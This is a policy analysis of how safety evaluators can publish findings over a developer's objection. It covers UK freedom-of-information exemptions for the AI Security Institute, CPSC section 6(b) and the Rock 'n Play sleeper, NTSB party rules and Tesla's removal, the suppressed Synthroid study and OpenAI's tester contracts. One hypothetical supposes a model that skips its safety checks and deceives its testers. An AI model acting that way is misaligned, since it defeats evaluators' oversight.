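The public agreements add little. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding. Its section on exchanging technical information mentions a possible new information-sharing programme with the institute but does not mention publication. The detailed terms on which developers give the institute access to unreleased models do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has a review right, an approval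 right or neither.

The institute's practice has varied. Its first results, published in May 2024, identified five models from major laboratories only by colours such as red and purple. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions. The institute's December 2025 report on trends across more than 30 models gave aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the institute published findings on a named model, Anthropic's Mythos, six days after the model was announced.

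Colours and averages let the institute publish some findings about dangerous abilities without exposing any one company, and they may have made developers more willing to cooperate. They are of limited use to a hospital or bank choosing between models, because it cannot tell which results apply to which product. Readers also do not know what the institute left out or whether a developer asked it to.

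Some tests have stayed secret. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the institute often did not disclose its results, or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Three unnamed people told the magazine that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, which had not previously been reported. The magazine also found that officials had thought it more important to keep the laboratories cooperative than to risk losing access by antagonising them. A developer with no formal right to stop publication may still have considerable influence over an evaluator that is worried about losing access.

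Members of Parliament have had trouble finding out even which models the institute tests. In January 2026 one asked whether the institute had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on such testing, for commercial and security reasons, though it aims to publish results where possible. His answer is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

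No published ICO decision seems to concern a request for the institute's own test results. The closest is the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), which concerns a request for the Home Office's evaluation of AI tools it had piloted for processing asylum applications. The Commissioner allowed the Home Office to withhold the evaluation under section 41 and under section 35, which protects the formulation of government policy. A supplier's consent would not have removed the section 35 ground, because that ground belongs to the government.

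In another case, the science department released some information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment and withheld the rest, partly on commercial grounds. The Commissioner again upheld the refusal, in the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025). A consultancy did get an answer when it asked whether the department had run trials under the OpenAI memorandum. The department had run none, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). But the consultancy did not ask for anything confidential that OpenAI had supplied.

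Suppose the institute had found the model that skips its safety checks. Section 41 would probably protect the developer's training notes, unless the developer agreed to release them or the public interest justified a breach of confidence. The institute's own finding is different because its staff produced it rather than simply obtaining it from the developer. The developer would do better to argue commercial harm under section 43, and the institute would have to weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing that the model deceives its testers. The government could also rely on exemptions of its own, such as national security. Under most of the Act's exemptions, an authority may refuse to confirm that it holds the information, so a requester might never learn that the test took place.

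The table shows how an affected party's answer changes the position under each law.

| Law | Yes | No | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, member state's document | Removes the state's objection; the institution can still apply an exception | Blocks release if the state gives reasons under a listed exception | The institution applies the exceptions itself |
| EU, company's document | Weakens the case for an exception | The institution considers it and decides | The institution decides |
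| UK environmental information, reg. 12(5)(f) | Ends the exception | Keeps the exception available, subject to the other conditions and the public interest | Is not consent, but release is possible if there is no duty of confidence |
| UK FOI Act, s. 41 | Ends that party's claim but not other people's | Blocks release only if someone could successfully sue | Leaves any duty of confidence in place |
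| UK FOI Act, s. 43 | Is evidence against harm to that party | Needs evidence of likely harm, then a public-interest test | Leaves the authority to show harm by other means |
| Canada, s. 20 | Permits release but does not require it | Blocks release of protected information, unless the safety override applies; no override for trade secrets | The institution decides without the company's arguments |
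| Western Australia | Ends the exemption for commercial information | The agency considers it and decides | The agency decides after reasonable efforts to consult |

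## Two US safety agencies that can publish over a company's objection

FOIA's exemption for confidential business information has no exception for safety, but Congress has passed statutes that let two agencies publish safety information a company wants to keep private. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, can do so fairly freely. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees household goods, must meet a list of conditions. In its best-known case, the CPSC did not warn parents about a baby sleeper by name until 14 months after asking the manufacturer about 15 deaths.

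### Section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, codified in *Public disclosure of information*, sets the conditions. Before the CPSC publishes information that would let the public readily identify a product's manufacturer, it must normally send the manufacturer a summary 15 days ahead and let it comment. The CPSC must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances. If the manufacturer asks, the CPSC must publish the manufacturer's comments too.

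If the manufacturer claims that a document is inaccurate and the CPSC decides to publish it anyway, the manufacturer gets another five days' notice and may ask a federal court to stop publication. The court may do so if the CPSC failed to take those reasonable steps. If the CPSC asks for a fast hearing, the court has to rule within 30 days. The CPSC can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it.

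So far this is a consultation rule with a right to sue. Section 6(b)(5) gives stronger protection to what companies report about their own products. A company must tell the CPSC when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a seriously hazardous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of injury or death. The CPSC may not publish what the company reports unless one of these conditions holds:

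- the CPSC has issued a formal complaint alleging that the product is a substantial hazard;
- it has accepted a written settlement, such as a recall plan, instead of bringing a complaint;
- the company agrees to publication;
- the CPSC publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure with less than the usual notice.

The company's agreement is therefore enough to lift this restriction, but the CPSC can also publish without it. In practice its options are more limited than the list suggests, because a settlement also needs the company's signature and a complaint starts a legal case. The remaining option is the safety finding, which Congress added only in 2008. The finding depends on urgency, so a serious danger whose disclosure could wait 15 days may not qualify.

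The safety finding also does not let the CPSC publish trade secrets or other information covered by FOIA's Exemption 4, which section 6(a) separately forbids it to disclose. Since *Argus Leader* widened that exemption, a company could argue that its reports of deaths are also confidential under section 6(a). If a court agreed, the CPSC could not publish those reports on the basis of a safety finding alone.

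Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information submitted pursuant to section 15(b) of the CPSA*, the extra protection in section 6(b)(5) applies to a company's report and to the parts of staff documents that summarise or analyse it, but not to information that staff obtain independently. If a parent or a coroner tells the CPSC about a death, only the rules on notice, accuracy and fairness apply. CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023) recounts that the Supreme Court decided in 1980 that those rules also apply to FOIA requests, so a journalist cannot use FOIA to avoid them.

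### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of the toy company Mattel, launched the Rock 'n Play in October 2009. It held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle, and Fisher-Price marketed it for overnight sleep, although paediatricians advised parents to lay babies flat on a firm surface. The fullest account of what followed is *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a report by staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, who obtained thousands of internal documents.

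In 2010 the CPSC proposed a rule that would have limited the angle of infant sleep products to five degrees. Fisher-Price asked it to accommodate the Rock 'n Play, and the CPSC left inclined sleepers out of the rule. The exclusion mattered later because section 6(b) largely stops applying when the CPSC has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks one of its safety rules, and no mandatory rule limited the Rock 'n Play's angle.

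Fisher-Price learned of a death in the sleeper in 2012. By February 2018 it had reported 15 deaths to the CPSC, which privately asked it for a full report. Fisher-Price replied ten days later that one of the 15 had involved a different product, which left 14. It also knew of eight babies who had stopped breathing or shown distress, but it denied that the sleeper was defective. On the same day, CPSC staff put the number of deaths at 17, and a senior compliance official wrote, "Holy cow! We need to discuss this."

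In April 2018 Fisher-Price presented a consultant's analysis that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib. CPSC staff did not accept it, partly because it did not count cribs that families hand down or buy second-hand. But they also thought they had too little data to call the sleeper a substantial hazard. The CPSC hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, to test whether sleeping at an incline made babies more likely to roll over and suffocate.

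While this was going on, the CPSC issued one public alert. On 31 May 2018 it announced that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urged parents to use the restraints. Because of section 6(b), it named neither Fisher-Price nor the Rock 'n Play. A parent who read the alert could reasonably have gone on using a Rock 'n Play with the straps fastened. Yet Fisher-Price's report had included a baby who suffocated in December 2017 after, by his parents' account, they had strapped him in. (A Fisher-Price executive later told the committee that the police thought he might not have been wearing the restraint.)

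In early 2019 the magazine *Consumer Reports* asked the CPSC for data on deaths and injuries from consumer products. Section 6(b) required the CPSC to remove the names of products and manufacturers, but the agency sent the data with the names left in. It then asked the magazine to destroy the data, and the magazine refused. The magazine's reporters found at least 29 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play and on 1 April asked the CPSC for comment.

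That same day the CPSC told Fisher-Price it would issue a warning about the Rock 'n Play by name. It gave the company 24 hours to comment, because babies might be in danger of death. Fisher-Price asked for changes to the wording. It also offered a recall that would have stopped sales but sent existing owners only a new warning label. The CPSC insisted on a refund option. The warning appeared on 5 April and the recall followed on 12 April. By then Fisher-Price had sold 4.7 million of the sleepers, and the recall notice reported more than 30 deaths.

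The committee's staff later reported more than 50 deaths over the product's ten years on sale. They also found that neither the CPSC nor Fisher-Price had been planning a recall before *Consumer Reports* called, and concluded that without the mistake the sleeper might still have been on sale in 2021. This is possible but not certain. The CPSC's head of compliance told the committee that the agency's sudden urgency came from Mannen's early results, reports of more deaths and the accidental release. Mannen's final report in September 2019 found none of the inclined sleepers she evaluated safe for infant sleep, so the CPSC would have had strong grounds for a warning by then. But that was five months after the recall, and the timing of the CPSC's letter suggests that the magazine's call determined the recall date.

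The CPSC could have published a safety finding in 2018, so the committee, which blamed section 6(b) for the silence, went too far in claiming that the agency could not have released information about the deaths without litigation. The CPSC may also have been free to publish some of what it had learned independently, since it had proposed a standard for inclined sleepers in 2017 and the notice rules do not cover information about a rulemaking. Section 6(b) probably did more to make the agency cautious than to stop it from publishing. An agency that has to defend a warning's accuracy in court will want better evidence than a parent would need to stop using a product.

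In a survey published a year after the recall by the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, one in ten of the childcare centres that looked after babies were still using inclined sleepers. Congress has since banned the sleepers (letter from the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2022).

### The case for the rule and against it

Manufacturers argue that section 6(b) protects them in exchange for having to report possible defects in their own products. *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), a document on the website of the law firm Mintz, argues that companies report more readily if they need not fear inaccurate or misleading publicity. When the CPSC proposed to loosen its section 6(b) regulation in 2014, trade associations warned that the changes would expose the public to misleading information and could make companies less willing to cooperate.

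The argument about accuracy is reasonable. If Fisher-Price was right that one of the 15 deaths had involved another product, asking the manufacturer removed an error. The argument about cooperation is weaker, because the law requires companies to report. It still has some force, since each company initially decides whether its evidence is serious enough to report.

Critics reply that companies seldom use the rule to correct mistakes. *Delay and Secrecy* (2019), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that big businesses use it to delay the release of safety information. David Friedman, a former acting head of the highway safety agency, pointed out that his agency could call for the recall of millions of Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew. Eliot Kaye, then a CPSC commissioner, told Congress in 2019: "People die because of Section 6(b)." The House committee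 recommended repealing the section.

The duty to be accurate is easier to defend than the special protection for companies' own reports. A manufacturer has an incentive to describe deaths involving its product as favourably as it honestly can, so its report is unlikely to be unfair to it. Yet section 6(b)(5) makes these reports harder to publish than accounts from outsiders, which are more likely to contain mistakes.

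Section 6(b) does not apply to reports of harm posted on SaferProducts.gov, the CPSC's public database. As an example, the CPSC's 2023 proposal said the agency could announce that the site had received 15 reports about a named company's lamp without notifying the company, but would have to notify it if the announcement also told people to stop using the lamp. The agency can therefore release the raw evidence more easily than its own conclusion, which is the opposite of what AI evaluators usually want.

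Section 6(b) was still in force in 2026. The CPSC proposed changes to its section 6(b) regulation in 2014 and 2023 but withdrew both proposals in August 2025, in a notice printed alongside CPSC's *Disclosure of Interests in Commission Proceedings* (2025). In September, the CPSC (2026) announced that it had removed several obsolete rules, but this regulation was not one of them.

The CPSC has only one remaining member, acting chairman Peter Feldman, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*. In 2025 he and a colleague voted to delegate almost all of the commission's powers to the chairman, and the colleague then resigned. No court had ruled on whether that was lawful, and a company contesting a safety finding might well raise the point. The agency still warns the public about products by name. In June 2026 it renewed a warning about Otteroo's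 infant neck floats, which it had first issued in 2022 after one reported drowning, one serious injury and dozens of rescues by caregivers.

### How companies join an NTSB investigation

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not regulate anyone. Its investigators often need help from the engineers who built the aircraft or car, so the investigator in charge may invite the manufacturer to take part as a "party". Each representative must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which sets out the terms together with its attached guidance.

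A party to an NTSB investigation may not withhold relevant information from the agency. It may not send lawyers, or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation. Until the board adopts its final report, only the NTSB may publish findings, and it releases only verified facts. The party may not give the public its own analysis of the accident. If it needs to warn customers about a danger, it must first show the investigator a draft and get permission.

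In return, the company learns quickly what went wrong and can start fixing it. Its engineers help compile the notes of their investigative group, may record their objections, and see a draft of the factual report. The company may also submit its own proposed findings. But the NTSB does not need the company's agreement to the factual report, and it does its own analysis.

A company that joins an investigation also risks losing some confidentiality. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB may share one party's confidential information with the other parties, though it undertakes to protect that information as far as possible. The NTSB can still obtain information from a company that stays out, by issuing a subpoena and enforcing it in court.

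### The power to publish trade secrets

Under 49 U.S.C. 1114, the NTSB may disclose information related to a trade secret "to the public to protect health and safety". The statute does not require the owner's consent, but the board must first notify the people concerned and let them comment, in writing or in a closed session, unless the delay would endanger health or safety.

The board's regulations allow it to use the power when disclosure is necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of the probable cause. This limits publication to what readers need to understand and check the result. The statute adds that the board may disclose such information only in a way designed to preserve its confidentiality, which is an awkward condition for a power to inform the public. The sensible reading is that the board should reveal no more of the secret than safety requires.

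Companies also send the NTSB safety information unrelated to any accident investigation. The board must not disclose this information if it finds that disclosure would inhibit people from volunteering information of that type. The NTSB has to make a finding of this effect, whereas the court in *Critical Mass* presumed it.

### Tesla's removal in 2018

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. The crash raised questions about Autopilot, Tesla's system for handling some driving tasks. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation and then published data from the crash. An NTSB spokesman told reporters on 1 April that the agency was unhappy about the release, according to a timeline in Fortune (2018). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter the next day that Tesla immediately releases critical crash data affecting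 public safety, and that "to do otherwise would be unsafe".

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described the next events in a letter to Musk (NTSB, 2018). On 6 April he explained the rules to Musk by telephone, and Musk told him that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April Tesla issued another press statement without consulting the NTSB. Sumwalt considered it incomplete and objected that it speculated about the cause of the crash. On 11 April he told Musk that Tesla was no longer a party.

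Tesla announced that it had withdrawn from the NTSB's investigation of a fatal Model X crash. Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* that it did so to pre-empt its removal. According to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*, Tesla said it withdrew because the agreement barred it from releasing information about Autopilot, which it said harmed public safety.

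Tesla lost its place in the investigation over a statement about the cause of the crash, at a time when it was publicly blaming the driver. The agreement allowed safety warnings with permission. Tesla's objection still had some merit, because drivers may want to know about a fault long before the NTSB adopts its final report. The ban on comment stops a company from publishing only the data that favour it, but it also makes everyone wait for the NTSB.

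After Tesla left the investigation, the NTSB still expected the company to answer requests for data (AutoConnectedCar, 2018), and Tesla remained a party to two other investigations of its cars.

### Who decides, how fast, and what a refusal costs

Each agency decides for itself whether to publish. Section 6(b) lets a manufacturer ask a court to block the CPSC, while the NTSB's disclosure statute doesn't provide for such a lawsuit. The NTSB's power to override an objection also covers trade secrets, unlike the CPSC's.

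The two agencies' notice periods are similar, normally 15 days at the CPSC and at least ten under the NTSB's regulations. Both statutes allow faster action in an emergency, but the NTSB's regulations require the ten days "in all instances", which leaves some doubt about how quickly it would act. The notice period did little to delay the Rock 'n Play warning, because the CPSC cut it to a day once it had decided to act. The agency spent most of the 14 months gathering evidence and corresponding with a company that denied there was a problem.

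Fisher-Price lost very little by resisting. It went on selling a product that had brought in $35 million worldwide in 2017, while parents had only an alert that did not mention the product. By contrast, a company that falls out with the NTSB loses its place in the investigation, its early view of the evidence and its chance to comment on the draft report. The investigation continues with less of the company's technical help, and the board can still publish.

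Subpoena power makes this possible, and it would be the hardest part to copy in an NTSB for AI. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill could adopt the party agreement word for word, but if it expelled the developer for breaking the rules, it would probably lose access to the model too.

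## The thyroid drug study that its sponsor kept from publication

A university researcher who tests a company's product works under a contract that may let the company decide what she can publish. Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), signed such a contract in May 1988, and it kept her results out of print until 1997.

Dong was comparing versions of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of its own (hypothyroidism). The manufacturer of Synthroid, the leading brand, said cheaper versions were not bioequivalent, meaning the body would not absorb the same amount of hormone from them at the same rate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no approved standard for checking this.

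The fullest account of the case is *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, where Drummond Rennie was a deputy editor. Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, approached Dong in 1987, a year after she had published a letter that favoured the brand. Both Flint and Dong expected the study to favour Synthroid too.

The contract set out the study's design and statistical analysis. It also made Dong's data confidential, "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". The clause listed no grounds for refusing consent and set no deadline. Dong assumed the clause was routine.

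### The result and the refusal

For *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism*, Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997) gave 22 women with hypothyroidism four products in random order, each for six weeks: Synthroid, one rival brand and two generics. They measured how much thyroid hormone reached the blood, how high it peaked and how fast, and did not learn which product was which until they had finished the analysis. Under the FDA's general criterion, two products are bioequivalent if the ratio between them, allowing for statistical uncertainty, lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Every pair passed, with ratios between 0.95 and 1.07. They concluded that most patients could use any of the four.

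At the end of 1990, Dong sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint. Boots spent the next four years disputing them and complained to UCSF's chancellor and all its vice chancellors. The university investigated twice and found only minor problems. In August 1994 it told Boots that suppressing the paper would be an unprecedented intrusion on academic freedom.

JAMA accepted the paper that November after five experts had reviewed it. On 13 January 1995, twelve days before the publication date, Dong withdrew it. A university lawyer had told her that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

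The clause did not bind the company. In mid-1995 Gilbert Mayor, who had monitored the study for Boots, and two co-authors published a 16-page reanalysis of Dong's data in a journal where Mayor was an associate editor. They reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge the people who had done the study. Doctors could now read the sponsor's criticism without being able to read the original paper. The American Thyroid Association narrowly rejected a motion to ask for the paper's release. Its members had not been able to read the paper, and Dong's senior co-author, Francis Greenspan, stayed away from the debate partly because the clause forbade him to discuss the paper.

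The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. On 7 November the FDA told Knoll, as the company was now called after another takeover, that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid, and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's results. Less than three weeks later Knoll agreed not to block the paper, in a deal that also gave it a forum for its own view, according to The Pink Sheet's *Knoll/UCSF agreement allows publication of Synthroid study*. JAMA published the paper, its content unchanged, on 16 April 1997. Publication had still depended on Knoll's consent, which the company gave once refusing had become more trouble than it was worth.

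### Whether the objections had merit

Boots criticised statistical methods that it had agreed to in the contract, and complained that Dong had omitted procedures the contract did not require. It also alleged breaches of research ethics, but did not respond when UCSF asked for specifics it could investigate.

A more substantial objection concerned the hormone that patients' own bodies make. A blood test cannot distinguish it from the hormone in a tablet, so different tablets can look more alike than they are. Suppose a patient's own thyroid accounts for 50 units in the blood, one tablet adds 50 and another adds 35. The second tablet delivers 30% less, but the totals are 100 and 85, a ratio of 0.85, inside the FDA's range. If the researcher first subtracts the patient's own 50 units, the ratio is 0.70, outside the range. Mayor and his co-authors made this kind of subtraction, called baseline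 correction. They accepted that the four products appeared bioequivalent without it, but said the products were not therapeutically equivalent once it was applied.

Later opinion has favoured the company on the general point. Three societies of hormone specialists warned in their *Joint Position Statement on the Use and Interchangeability of Thyroxine Products* (2004) that uncorrected tests might pass products that differed by as much as 33%. One of them, the American Thyroid Association, got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll in 1997. All the drug regulators surveyed for *The bioequivalence study design recommendations for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* recommend baseline correction for substances that the body itself makes.

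But the societies were discussing tests on healthy volunteers. Dong's patients had hypothyroidism, and replacement treatment largely shuts down the gland's remaining hormone production. They also took levothyroxine throughout the study, so subtracting a reading taken before a dose would have removed hormone from earlier tablets, which was part of what the study was trying to measure. The company's correction produced some negative hormone levels, which are impossible.

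Average levels of thyrotropin, the hormone that doctors measure when they adjust a patient's dose, were similar on all four products. But individual patients' levels differed, and Rennie accepted that this might matter to someone who switches. *Comparative Effectiveness of Generic vs Brand-Name Levothyroxine in Achieving Normal Thyrotropin Levels* (Brito, Ross and colleagues, 2020) matched 2,285 new users of generics with the same number of new users of brands, mostly Synthroid. Within three months, 75.4% of the generic group and 76.9% of the brand group had normal levels, a difference that could easily be chance. This supports Dong's conclusion for people starting treatment, though most of them had mild disease and took low doses. It does not settle the question about switching, because the study excluded patients who switched.

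A study of 22 women could not have resolved all this, and the researchers called for further studies. But the company could have made all these points in a published reply, as it eventually did in JAMA.

### Why the university did not defend the researchers

UCSF changed its view of the contract's legal risk, but not its view of the science. Its first lawyer told Dong that the clause was unlikely to cause a problem. That lawyer also said that the university would defend her, according to a 1996 letter from Public Citizen to the FDA, which the Alexander Law Group has republished. A new lawyer then took over while Boots was negotiating the sale of its drug business. If publication lowered the price, Boots might claim very large damages. The German company BASF paid $1.4 billion for the business in March 1995, two months after Dong withdrew the paper. Greenspan said that Boots had twice threatened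 to sue, which Boots denied.

The University of California's policy forbade such clauses, but the lawyers disagreed about the consequences. The first lawyer thought that the clause was incompatible with university rules and with the purpose of the rest of the contract, and that the company knew it was dealing with a university, where researchers have a duty to publish. UCSF later concluded that Dong had, without the university's permission, signed away her right to publish, and that a court would enforce the clause. If she published against advice, the university would no longer have to defend her or pay any damages.

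UCSF could have asked a judge to decide between these readings before anyone published. It suggested this to the researchers, but they feared a long court battle and having to face any later lawsuit alone, and the plan was dropped.

Rennie doubted that the company would have sued a university that stood behind its staff, because of the bad publicity. He may have been right, but his own journal had lost a paper it wanted, and the university would have faced the lawsuit if he was wrong. UCSF had made a worse mistake earlier by banning clauses that let a sponsor block publication without checking contracts for them. Until 1993 it had no general requirement for a central office to review these contracts, and its lawyers saw Dong's only after she had signed it.

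Another researcher, Nancy Olivieri, had come to doubt that a drug for removing excess iron from the body worked, and feared that it might be dangerous. She broke her confidentiality agreement by presenting her results at a meeting, although the manufacturer tried to stop her. Her audience learned of the possible danger, but she risked a lawsuit, and on her lawyer's advice she would not speak to Rennie.

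### What the delay cost

Dong and her colleagues calculated that replacing Synthroid with the other products might save $356 million a year. Public Citizen estimated that the delay had cost $258 million at wholesale prices between 1993 and May 1996, assuming that publication would have cut Synthroid's market share from 85% to 25%. Both figures depend on doctors and patients switching. Nearly four months after the paper appeared, the company said sales had not changed, according to the Daily Bruin (1997), a student newspaper. It was early to judge the paper's effect, and the company had by then had almost two years to present its criticisms to doctors without a reply.

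Buyers sued, alleging that Knoll's fraud had made them pay too much. The settlement gave $88 million to consumers and $46 million to insurers and similar payers, according to *Scheibel, Sandra B. v. BASF Corporation* (Easterbrook, 2003), a later ruling on the lawyers' fees. Knoll also agreed to pay $41.8 million to settle with 37 states, according to The Pink Sheet's *Knoll Synthroid settlement*.

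These sums total about $176 million. The trial judge in *In re Synthroid Marketing Litigation*, Bucklo, put the whole market at $600 million a year and Synthroid's share at 70 to 90%, so the company paid less than half of one year's Synthroid sales. According to The Pink Sheet's *Knoll Synthroid*, about 778,000 consumers were due at least $84 or $55 each, depending on when they first bought the drug. They received the money in autumn 2003, nearly 13 years after Boots received Dong's results.

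### How common such clauses were

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. They published the results in a letter to JAMA and a Danish version, *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*. In 22 trials, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints. None of the articles about the trials mentioned these constraints. Of 44 protocols from 2004, 61% gave the company ownership of the data or approval of the manuscript, according to a blog post, *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006).

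These numbers show how often companies had the power to block publication, not how often they used it. The older sample contained only trials with published results, so it could not include any that a sponsor had suppressed altogether. A national drug industry body still objected to the findings and formally accused the researchers of scientific misconduct, as Gornall (2009) reported in *Industry attack on academics*.

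*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covered a much larger sample of 647 trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the trial protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. The researchers had planned to count these two rights separately but merged them because the wording was so ambiguous, so the 86% doesn't show how many companies had a veto. Academics who signed these agreements may also not have known which right the company had.

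The same team found a published article for 61% of the trials with such a right and 72% of those with no constraints. This is weak evidence that sponsors were blocking papers, because only 39 trials had no constraints and most of those were run by academics rather than companies.

The most recent of these surveys, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021), covers 42 trials that Danish committees approved in 2012 and 2013. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues obtained the documents through freedom-of-information requests, and had to sign confidentiality agreements to get them. They found explicit constraints in 29 of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored, and in one of the other ten. The company could delay publication in 21 trials. In 13, the researchers had to comply with the company's comments, which is close to giving it a right of approval.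 No consent form mentioned any of these constraints, although many people join trials in the hope of helping others.

### Remedies that change the contract

A university can refuse to sign such a contract. Kasenda and colleagues report that Mello and colleagues surveyed American medical schools in 2004, and about 85% of the 107 that answered said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. The other 15% would allow it, so a sponsor that is refused can try another school or a commercial testing firm. For this reason, Rennie wanted the associations of universities to set a common standard. An AI evaluator that depends on a single developer is less able to refuse, and OpenAI's contract for outside testers has a clause requiring written approval, much like Flint's.

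A fixed review period lets the sponsor comment on a paper but not block its publication. The University of California's policy allowed 30 days for comment and another 60 if the sponsor wanted to file a patent. After that the researcher could publish with or without the sponsor's agreement. Under this policy, Boots would have had at most three months to comment, and it could still have published its reanalysis. This seems the best of the contractual remedies, but it works only if the comments are advisory and the sponsor cannot restart the period by asking for more changes. The 13 Danish trials in which researchers had to comply with comments would not meet the first condition.

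The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish, and editors may decline a paper if the sponsor controlled that freedom. The rule gives researchers a good argument before they sign a contract, but it is hard to enforce. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 articles whose authors suggested they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of them contained a restriction on publication. The rule also doesn't help once a sponsor has blocked a paper. JAMA was willing to publish Dong's paper all along, but could not do so until Knoll relented.

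### Remedies that make consent irrelevant

Since 2005 the same editors have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient. Registration reveals that a trial exists and what it set out to measure, though not its results, so outsiders can notice when the results fail to appear. This would have helped the FDA, because Knoll did not mention Dong's study in its correspondence about Synthroid's promotion until July 1995, more than four years after receiving the results.

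Some laws go further and require companies to post results. A 2007 American law requires whoever is responsible for a covered trial, usually the sponsor, to post summary results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The European Union has a similar rule. This duty applies even if a contract says otherwise or the sponsor refuses to let the researcher publish.

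Compliance has been patchy. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in the *Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the 4,209 American trials then due, and on time or late for 64%. The FDA could impose heavy daily fines but had not yet done so. The statute also exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest stage of drug testing, and that exemption might cover a small comparison of how patients absorb four tablets.

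Even full compliance would not have given Dong what she wanted, because the sponsor would have posted the figures and she might still have been unable to publish her own analysis. But the figures would have been public by about the end of 1991, so other specialists could have judged the dispute over baseline correction.

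## What OpenAI's contract lets testers publish, and what evaluators ask for

OpenAI asks outside organisations to test its models before release, offers to pay them, and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. It published some of the terms in November 2025, in an appendix to its web post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. The terms give OpenAI the right to approve what testers publish, like the right Flint had over Betty Dong's thyroid study.

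The appendix has three passages. The tester is a "Supplier" in the first two and a "Researcher" in the last, so the passages probably come from different contracts, and possibly no tester signed all three. OpenAI describes them as illustrative excerpts and marks an omission in one, so the full contracts may contain terms that loosen or tighten these.

### The three passages

The publication terms cover the supplier's "work product", which includes anything the supplier creates or discovers during the job. Depending on the contract, either the supplier owns this work or OpenAI owns it and licenses it back. The supplier may use it for non-commercial research, academic publication and education, but needs advance written permission to disclose OpenAI's confidential information and must submit anything it plans to publish for "review and approval in writing" first. Even a report with nothing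 confidential in it therefore needs OpenAI's approval.

Confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and anything the supplier created or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the supplier's proposed publication date. The definition applies separately to each version and each snapshot (a copy of the model saved during development).

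The second passage is broader. It makes all of the supplier's work product confidential, whichever model it concerns, along with any information about OpenAI's business, technology or customers that the supplier obtains through the work. An evaluator's finding is therefore OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the evaluator makes it. The agreement's terms are also confidential, so the supplier cannot show readers the clause that governs its report, although OpenAI can. The passage shares some exceptions with the UK government's template, such as one for information that becomes public, but has none for information the recipient works out independently.

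The researcher's terms are more generous. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. In noncommercial work, the researcher may publish without asking if the results come from a version OpenAI has made generally available. Results from any other version need written approval. Independent work is exempt only if the people who did it had no access to the confidential information, so the exemption is little help to a small evaluator whose whole staff has seen it.

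The researcher may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided the researcher tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. An evaluator could therefore hand over its findings in response to a subpoena, but it could not rely on this permission to disclose them just because it thought a regulator ought to know.

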